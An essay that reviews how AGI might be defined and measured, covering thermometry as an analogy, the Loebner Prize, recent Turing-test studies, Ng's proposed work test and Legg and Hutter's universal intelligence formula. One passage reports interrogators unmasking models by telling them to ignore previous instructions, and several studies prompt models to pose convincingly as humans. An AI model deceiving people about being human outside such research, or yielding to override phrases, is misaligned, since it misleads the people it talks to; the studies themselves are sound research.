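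In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other if any of them is to be trusted. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers made of two different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This agreement was a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them right, and the test required hardly any theory of heat. Lord Kelvin later based an absolute scale on the theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. Experiments then connected that scale with real gas thermometers.

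Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use the results to improve it. A small example in NYU's notes concerns Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel affected the result unless it started at the temperature of the mixture, which was the very thing he wanted to find out. Chang's suggestion is to start the vessel halfway between the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat until the error is small enough. The notes compare this with Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by improving a guess x step by step:

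xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ)

Newton's method can also fail, for instance if the first guess is too far off.

The history of thermometry offers some support to people who want to build AGI without defining it. Scientists began measuring temperature without a theory of it, and if they had insisted on a final definition early on, they would probably have chosen a wrong one. But the history doesn't support having no test, because scientists made progress by repeatedly comparing crude instruments. Regnault could discredit mercury thermometers only because people had already built them. The analogy supports starting with a rough test, provided that people are prepared to replace it.

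It also suggests a check test designers could make today. If two teams independently write tests of general intelligence to the same specification, the tests should rank a set of machines in roughly the same order. If they don't, something is wrong with the specification. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the specification is right, because both tests might reward the same irrelevant thing, such as memorised facts. Chang makes a similar point about the rival instruments that followed the potter Josiah Wedgwood's clay pieces for measuring very high temperatures. According to NYU's notes, their main strength was "in their agreement with each other", since each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's.

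But the analogy has serious limits. Regnault's method assumes that a physical property has only one value in a given situation, which may not be true of intelligence. A machine could be better than a person at proofs and worse at planning a journey, with no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. A rough test of intelligence may also get worse with use because developers study it, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water. Progress on measuring temperature was also slow, with more than 150 years between Halley's complaint and Regnault's results.

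### What language models had instead of a definition

AI research started without a clear definition of intelligence. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that by calling this a conjecture, the organisers avoided having to define their terms. Bender regards the name as marketing that tied together unrelated projects for a funder. But one of those projects, research on neural networks, eventually led to today's language models.

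A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gave it one tenth. Because the right answers are already in the text, nobody has to label it by hand or define intelligence to train the model.

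Developers also used benchmarks to test whether a model could pass an exam or write a working program, because a lower loss alone does not show that it can. Later stages of training added other kinds of feedback, including people's ratings of a model's answers. OpenAI trained o3, a model released in 2025, to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. It did this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

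People who cite this history as proof that definitions and tests were a distraction are treating three claims as one: that builders need no definition of intelligence, no test of the finished machine, and no feedback along the way.

The history is strong evidence that developers don't need an agreed definition of intelligence. They built systems that can write essays, solve mathematical problems and program computers using a method whose objective does not mention intelligence. Wang could reply that the developers revealed a working definition by choosing what to train and test. But needing a working definition in this sense is a much weaker requirement than the one Tintner had in mind, since developers could disagree completely about what intelligence is and still use the same loss curve to track progress.

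Developers have improved their models without a test that settles whether a system is AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told AI Magazine (2025) that whether people declare AGI in 2026 or 2028 matters far less than steady progress from year to year. A company that sells each new model has an obvious reason to think so, but his view seems to fit how the models improved. The lack of a test caused trouble only when people asked whether AGI had been achieved. According to Aguilera Briones, after the team that studied GPT-4 wrote of "sparks" of AGI, critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Reactions to o3 split in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen thought he had seen AGI, while others thought the improvement was marginal.

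The history gives no support to the claim that builders need no feedback. Without a loss to reduce, the training program would have no basis for adjusting the model. Progress also seems to be fastest where feedback is easy to get. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report rapid gains on tasks where success is easy to verify, and see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Difficulty may explain part of this gap, since open-ended research is also harder for people.

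During development, someone deciding which of two models to keep often needs to know only which one gets more answers right. Deciding whether the finished machine is an AGI requires knowing what it will do on tasks nobody has tried. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), a benchmark can show whether a system produces correct answers but not whether it used general intelligence to produce them. The paper's conclusion that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause from the correct answer is too strong, because a well-chosen set of unfamiliar tasks can at least rule out memorised answers.

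Nobody knows whether agreeing on a definition first would have helped the field. Researchers might have wasted years on a bad definition, or they might have started work sooner on abilities that text prediction does little to develop. For example, a system built like o3 cannot acquire a new skill from experience unless somebody retrains it. An early test that required systems to learn new skills as they worked would have exposed that gap.

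### Is AGI a useful target?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that the missing definition is a symptom of a deeper problem. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and the bomb affected the world immediately. By contrast, they expect that no particular level of ability will stand out as the threshold for AGI, and that even a very capable system will take decades to change the economy, because businesses have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread.

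They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be useful to know, but it depends on society as much as on the machine. An AI system cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients, however able it is.
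- **Humanlike internals.** Some researchers want to know whether a system really understands, reasons and plans as people do. These things are hard to observe, and developers keep finding ways to pass behavioural tests without them.
- **Performance on benchmarks.** This is the most common kind of definition. It encourages developers to build systems that beat the benchmark, whether or not they are useful.

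They conclude that people could meaningfully identify an AGI only in retrospect, after seeing its effects on the world. If a company announced that it had built one, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

Their comparison with the bomb is a convincing argument against expecting AGI's arrival to be obvious, but a less convincing one against thresholds in general. Many useful thresholds are invisible and have no sudden effect. For example, officials chose a blood alcohol limit for drivers even though risk rises gradually. The prediction that AI will take decades to spread is also based on earlier technologies that could not help with their own adoption.

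The authors, who criticise AGI as a milestone, allow one exception. They want early warning if AI systems might become able to speed up AI research without limit, because this could cause sudden changes. They say that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, because a system could meet the definition without being able to improve itself in this way, or could improve itself without meeting the definition. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made measuring progress toward such self-improvement the first item on the research agenda of their new organisation, STABL. They plan to repeat their rather demanding, open-ended research tests as models improve.

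Other critics object to the values that a definition can hide. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what is worth counting. OpenAI's definition uses economically valuable work as the standard, which leaves out unpaid work. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, while the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires them. The three critics do not think anyone can remove values from these choices. They want people to state the values openly and involve more of the public in the choices.

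*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to set well-founded goals, and notes that people disagree about both "intelligence" and "generality". This is a good reason to ask for more specific goals. But refusing to define anything would not solve the problem, because a developer who trains a model on computer code and tests it on mathematics has also decided which abilities are worth having.

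Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence will end the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some terms in politics, art and morality "essentially contested concepts", meaning that competent people will always apply them differently because using them is partly a way of praising something. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's conditions in the term AGI: it expresses approval, it has many parts, its meaning can shift with new cases, and its rival users know that they disagree. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets another condition, that everyone accepts the same original example. Human beings seem an obvious candidate, though Wang pointed out in 2007 that researchers can agree that people are intelligent and still copy quite different aspects of them.

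### Who still needs a threshold

A disputed term causes more difficulty in contracts, forecasts and laws than in research, because someone must eventually decide whether the term applies. Wang quotes a complaint that without a clear definition of AI, policymakers struggle to judge what systems will soon be able to do.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of experts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts thought the full automation of labour was as likely as not by 2116. These forecasts are already old, but people might call either milestone AGI, so the 69-year gap is a good reason not to ask simply when AGI will arrive.

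Different users also need different thresholds. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures should tolerate some false alarms, because acting too late could be worse than acting too early. A definition used to settle ownership should not tolerate them. Forecasters want a definition that follows a measurable trend, and people who only need a common vocabulary can accept a lot of vagueness. A single official definition of AGI would probably serve some of these purposes badly.

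The need for a threshold is a weak argument for defining intelligence, because laws and contracts can set thresholds without a definition. A law could apply to any system that can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack, or restrict what people allow a system to do without supervision. A contract can use a date or a sum of money, and in April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying their remaining payments to technological milestones. People who want to decide whether a system has general intelligence can agree on a procedure without agreeing on what intelligence is. Turing proposed this in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game.

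## What did the Loebner Prize and the Turing test show?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) chose a game because he saw a danger in answering "Can machines think?" by first defining "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would decide the answer, which he called absurd.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. A machine then takes the man's place, to see whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Most people who have run the test since then have left out the woman and had the interrogator talk to a person and a machine, both trying to seem human.

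In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994) explained the reasoning behind the Turing test. People show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from a person's must be intelligent too. Passing is supposed to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so an intelligent machine could still fail, such as Esterbrook's "baby" AGI that thinks well but cannot pretend to be human.

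Turing also predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Some organisers turned this into a pass mark. *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010), for example, gives fooling 30% of the judges as Turing's criterion. But *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prediction was separate from the test. Interrogators who chose at random between a person and a machine would be wrong half the time, so a machine that fools only 30% of interrogators is still fairly easy to spot.

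### The first Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991, an audience at Boston's Computer Museum watched what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, had established the prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the contest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that fooled people mostly by turning their statements into questions, and he had been unsettled by how easily they were fooled.

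Loebner insisted only that there be a contest every year and that somebody win a prize each time. The first winner would get $1,500. Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test.

The committee knew that no program of the time could do that, so it made the test easier. Each program or person discussed a single topic, announced in advance, and the judges had to converse naturally, "without trickery or guile". The committee recruited the ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

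Each judge was supposed to talk to six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each. Some of the rented computers failed, which left only two people in the contest, and the organisers cut the conversations to about seven minutes to meet press deadlines. The judges ranked all eight contestants from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won. Each judge also marked where in the ranking they thought the machines ended and the people began.

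The two people ranked first and second on average. The best program was Joseph Weintraub's, which five of the ten judges mistook for a person. Overall, the judges mistook programs for people in eight of 60 classifications. Three judges thought Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, was a machine, at least one of them because she knew too much about the subject.

Shieber, who served as a referee, thought that having two fewer human participants had distorted the results slightly. The organisers had told judges to expect at least two people. Because exactly two took part, a judge who mistook one of them for a program also had to label a program as human to reach that minimum. He guessed that this caused one or two of the eight mistakes.

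### How Weintraub won

Weintraub's program used methods that anyone familiar with ELIZA could recognise. Certain words triggered stock replies, and the program repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it produced a stock line about the weather and asked why the judge needed to say he was ready for fun. It garbled sentences ending in "aren't you" when it repeated them.

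"Whimsical conversation" was a clever choice of topic because it made nonsense acceptable, whereas nonsense would have been a failure in a program meant to discuss burgundy. Whenever a reply happened to fit, the judge could take it as wit.

Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, because they expected paranoid patients to be evasive and change the subject. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing that a typewriter alone could model a patient who never responds.

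The rules also protected the winner. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules banned both as trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. Goertzel's hope for a test that resists gaming depended on an examiner who was free to follow up odd answers, but the Loebner committee had taken away much of that freedom so that the programs would have a chance.

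### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber accepted, for the sake of argument, that the full Turing test is a good test of intelligence, but he objected to an annual prize for a restricted one. His model of a good prize was the £5,000 that the engineer Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977. Kremer's prize had a clear purpose and a task just beyond existing technology. Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize had neither.

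The contest's official purpose was to advance the scientific understanding of complex human behaviour. Loebner complained that people discussed the Turing test and AI but "nobody was doing anything about it", although the American AI association had several thousand members at the time. Others hoped the contest would educate the public. Instead, newspapers reported that a computer had fooled half the panel, Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, and Epstein concluded that there had been little progress since ELIZA. Dennett suggested that people might learn some social psychology from the contest, but Shieber replied that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

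The contest also did not serve Turing's purpose, because his argument depends on the interrogator being able to raise any subject. Limiting the conversation led to odd disputes as well. The organisers considered allowing whatever a judge might say to a stranger on an aeroplane, and the referees then had to decide whether someone discussing Washington could ask about dogs or marmosets. When a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees could not agree whether this was still Shakespeare. Shieber attributed these disputes to the committee limiting the subject but not the task. Withdrawing money from a bank account is a limited task that a machine can do, but a conversation about money can require almost any human knowledge.

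He illustrates his argument about timing with an imaginary prize, set up in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight of the year. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. With only a year until the next one, every sensible competitor builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the chairman announces that nobody has made any progress. Leonardo da Vinci has spent that time studying anatomy and the flight of birds, work that will eventually matter but won't help anyone win the next contest. At the second Loebner contest, in 1992, the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

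Shieber wanted Loebner to fund something more like a Nobel Prize. Specialists would check and nominate discoveries, and a committee of eminent people from several fields would reward one only when it was original and important enough. The discovery would not have to help a program in a Turing test. He thought any behavioural test limited enough for the machines of the day would reward tricks, and he cited DARPA's contests in extracting information from text, where competitors were turning to simpler methods such as spotting keywords.

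That last step goes too far, because DARPA's limited tests in speech recognition produced decades of falling error rates, even though many of the gains were just good engineering. But Shieber was right about the Turing test itself. The machines that eventually passed it came from work on predicting text, with no visible influence from the programs that won Loebner's contests.

### What became of the prize

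Loebner maintained that his prize was about method, not content, according to Shah and Warwick. On that view, the early contests were a way to learn how to run a Turing test. Some changes brought them closer to Turing's design. The organisers lifted the limit on topics in 1995, and from 2004 judges questioned a person and a program side by side instead of one at a time.

But other parts of the method changed too often to compare one year with another. Conversations lasted from 5 minutes to more than 20. Each contest from 2004 to 2009, except the one in 2008, had only four judges, and the 2007 contest recorded no scores. A requirement to display messages one character at a time put off competitors. Loebner held three of the contests in his own apartment and liked to use journalists as judges, partly because they could bring publicity. Shah and Warwick, who helped to arrange several contests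 and were openly critical of Loebner, thought the inconsistency was one reason the prize was unpopular.

Only three programs competed in each of the 2007 and 2009 contests. Jason Hutchens, a former entrant, advised others never to try anything innovative because nobody who did so had ever won. In 2010 Loebner offered $25,000 for a program that could pass in 25-minute conversations, or $3,000 for the best entry if none passed. Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest took place in 2019, with the larger prizes still unclaimed.

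### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025, gave the first strong evidence of a machine passing. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was which. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

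Every language model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules and some recent news. In some games the researchers added a persona, telling the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

The table shows how often the interrogator chose the machine over the real person. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%.

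| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The result for GPT-4.5 is robust, because both groups chose it over real people significantly more often than chance. LLaMa's pass is weaker among the students, who picked out the real person in 59 of 108 games, or 55%, which is not significantly better than guessing. With so few games, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 64%, so the result does not establish that they were unable to tell LLaMa from a person.

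Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Prolific participants played 396 games. Even with the extra time for interrogators, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

### What the persona did

GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers told it what sort of person to act as. The instruction could not have made the model better at mathematics or planning, so the score should not have risen so much if it measured general intelligence.

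The persona also resembles Weintraub's trick. A shy 19-year-old who types in slang has an excuse for short answers and for not knowing things. Jones and Bergen agree that style mattered, but argue that tricks alone cannot explain a pass, because the machine competes directly with a real person and has to seem more human about half the time. They add that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can imitate people, but it gives much less support to the claim that imitating people takes general intelligence.

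The interrogators' behavior supports the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their choice. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, the kind of probing that the 1991 rules had forbidden. This may be partly because better interrogators thought of these tactics.

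Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. A machine can therefore beat real people, because a real person may not fit that idea well. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

### Later tests

A Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* is relevant to Bergen's remark. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that their human participants received and asked it to write the imitator's prompt. They used that prompt in every game, adding only a limit on answer length. They expected the model to fail, partly because it had probably learned from far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language.

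It passed, with 17 judges right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided in their final verdicts. The 36 games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divide by the total, which gives (17 − 16)/36 ≈ 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small enough that the true value could be as high as about 0.36. Judges were wrong most often when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories and feelings or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

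So at least one newer model can write itself a convincing role, but this does not show that models can pass in every community. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

A machine can also fool people without being indistinguishable from them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, in 89%. The persona cut the human judges' accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, but barely affected GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the words. GPTZero did badly on ELIZA (59%),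 presumably because ELIZA's sentences lack the statistical patterns of a language model's. The detectors had an advantage, because they were newer than the models they were judging and may have learned from their output, but their results still show that the transcripts contained differences most people missed.

Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while the nine AI judges averaged 45%. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models judged each other in text discussions, and participants again sometimes mistook models for people. The largest of these studies, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), covers 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on tasks that include conversation, captioning images and estimating colours.

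Wellyanto and colleagues tested a harder version of the game, in which a machine had to imitate a particular person to that person's friends. They gave a language model access to ten years of an author's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. When the machine competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds, the test could have detected only a large difference.

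These variations make imitation harder, but they still don't test general ability. Skilled interrogators with hours to ask questions would learn more, and forecasters already use a long Turing test as one of several conditions in a question about AGI. But a machine could be better than any person at medicine or engineering and still lose the game by knowing too much, as Clay nearly did because of her knowledge of Shakespeare.

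### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng's proposal of January 2026 lets the judge choose what to test, as Turing's did, but the machine no longer has to pretend to be human. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the candidate gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work. Neither the machine nor the skilled professional it competes with knows the tasks beforehand. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

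Ng complains that programs in the Loebner contests needed to fake typing errors to fool judges. His test gives them no reason to, since the machine does not have to hide that it is a machine. Whimsical answers would not help either, because they would not solve a caller's billing problem. The judge can assign any kind of computer work and see whether the candidate learns over several days, which a seven-minute chat about burgundy could not show.

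Ng's test also has a clearer purpose than Loebner's. Ng wants to check companies' claims that they are close to AGI. He thinks these claims mislead students choosing a field and executives choosing investments. He would be pleased if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype. Shieber's objection about timing therefore has less force, at least as long as the test has no annual prize that someone must win.

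Other problems of the Loebner contest remain. The result still depends on the judge and the task the judge chooses. One judge might set a week of routine data entry and another a week of negotiating with suppliers, and passing the first would show much less than passing the second. Results from different years would be hard to compare for the same reason. A single job also cannot establish generality, however long it lasts. A judge who picked call-centre work would pass a system that does that work very well but can do nothing else.

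The obvious remedy is to use many judges and jobs, but each trial takes days and needs a skilled professional for comparison. Professionals also vary in skill, so the organisers would have to decide whether the machine must match an average one or the best. Some jobs, such as answering calls, would be fairly easy to score because the organisers can count how many callers got what they needed. For a business plan or legal advice, they would have to ask experts which version was better, preferably without telling them which the machine wrote.

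## Can one formula score the intelligence of any machine?

The judge in Ng's test chooses what the machine has to do, and so partly decides whether it passes. Legg and Hutter had already tried to do without a judge. Their formula scores a machine on every task a computer could generate, so nobody has to pick the tasks.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people, and the population of machines keeps changing. The test also could not rely on instructions, because a fly cannot follow them. Psychologists who test animals reward the right behaviour with food instead, and Legg and Hutter used numbers as rewards for machines. They acknowledged that, with rewards, a low score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it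 never worked out what the task was.

### Building the formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment, which is a program, returns an observation and a reward. In a very simple environment, the agent presses one of two buttons, sees a light, and gets a point or nothing. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Because the environment sets the rewards, nobody has to infer the agent's goal, which was the difficulty Loosemore raised.

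The next step is to add up the rewards. Some environments involve chance, so Legg and Hutter use the expected total, meaning the average over many runs. For a policy π in an environment μ, this is

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on. They consider only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

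They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Some human intelligence tests rely on it. In Raven's progressive matrices, a person chooses the shape that best continues a sequence, and the correct answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern.

The score, which they call universal intelligence, is the sum of weight times reward over all environments:

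Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

### Two agents and three environments

Suppose agent A repeats whatever action earned a reward last time, while agent B keeps looking for patterns, even where there are none. The table lists invented rewards for both agents in three environments, and the length of the shortest program that produces each environment on two different computers.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Length on computer 1 | Length on computer 2 |
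|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The paying button changes now and then | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The paying button follows a long pattern | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On computer 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.0125 = 0.5625, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.5125, so A ranks as more intelligent. On computer 2, the first and last weights swap. A now scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.6625, although neither agent behaves differently.

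The computer that determines the program lengths is called the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning it can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. But different universal machines make different things easy to express, just as one programming language may have a built-in command for something that takes a page of code in another.

This can change K by only a limited amount. Any program for one machine will run on another with a translator, so the two values of K differ by at most the length of a translator, whatever the environment. A 100-bit translator is negligible beside a million-bit program, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives most of the weight to the shortest programs, and 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. In the example, a two-bit change reversed the ranking.

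### Why nobody can compute the score

Nobody can compute K in general, even with unlimited time. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining which of them will eventually stop.

A short argument by contradiction gives the same result. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute K for any string of symbols. Someone could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose K is more than a million, and print it. The whole program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. But it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, so the program that computes K cannot exist.

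People can still find an upper limit for K by writing a short program, but they cannot be sure that no shorter one exists.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test they could run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They generate environments by writing random programs in a very simple programming language. Each extra symbol makes a particular program less likely to come up, so short programs appear more often, roughly as the formula requires. The test runs the agent in each environment for a fixed number of turns and averages the rewards:

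AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

The method doesn't require computing K, because environments that have a short program, or many programs, come up more often. A limit on running time cuts off programs that never stop. The remaining error is sampling error, which falls in inverse proportion to the square root of N. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 across environments, the average over 10,000 environments has a standard error of 0.003.

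Legg and Veness used AIQ to test several learning agents, and the resulting ranking was sensible. This is modest support for the formula, since the agents were all simple and researchers already had a good idea which were better. The test environments are short random programs, which are much more likely to reward pressing one button than to contain a maze or a conversation, so AIQ mostly measures how well an agent learns in very simple worlds.

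The choice of programming language also matters, because the language serves as the reference machine. In a 2011 discussion that Goertzel added to the comments on his essay with Wigmore, Tim Tyler suggested measuring progress with many computer-generated tests, as Legg was doing. Goertzel replied that which system scored best would depend on how people weighted the tests.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

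Hutter later helped to show how serious that problem is. In 2000, he had defined AIXI, an agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent has a higher universal intelligence under the formula than AIXI, but nobody could build it because it would need unlimited computing power.

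Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad reference machine can make AIXI act like any program, however stupid. For a policy such as always pressing the left button, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates, a situation they call hell. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight in AIXI's prior.

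Suppose the ordinary environments together have only 1% as much weight as the one with hell in it. If AIXI presses the right button, its expected reward is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If it expects more than 0.01 from continuing to press the left one, it will never try anything else. It also never finds out that hell isn't real, because the two kinds of environment look identical to an agent that always presses left.

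Someone can therefore choose a reference machine on which AIXI, designed for a different machine, scores as close to the minimum as they like. For almost any program a computer can run, they can also choose a reference machine on which that program scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A defender of the formula could reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers ways to exclude strange machines. One is to require that a short program on some standard machine can imitate the chosen one, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

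Others reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations of the same data is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that doing well in a simple environment should count for more than doing well in a complicated one.

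The theorem shows that rankings can change completely, not that they usually do. Legg and Veness got sensible results from an ordinary programming language, and researchers could repeat the test in five or six others to see whether the order holds, much as Regnault compared thermometers. But the formula still depends on human judgments about which languages are reasonable. Chollet proposed a rival formal measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he makes some of these judgments openly by specifying what knowledge a system may start with.

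### From prediction to compression

The choice of reference machine matters much less if the task is only to predict. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes for an ideal predictor that uses the same weights as AIXI. This is because a predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, even a bad one, whereas an agent that never presses the right button doesn't find out what it would have done.

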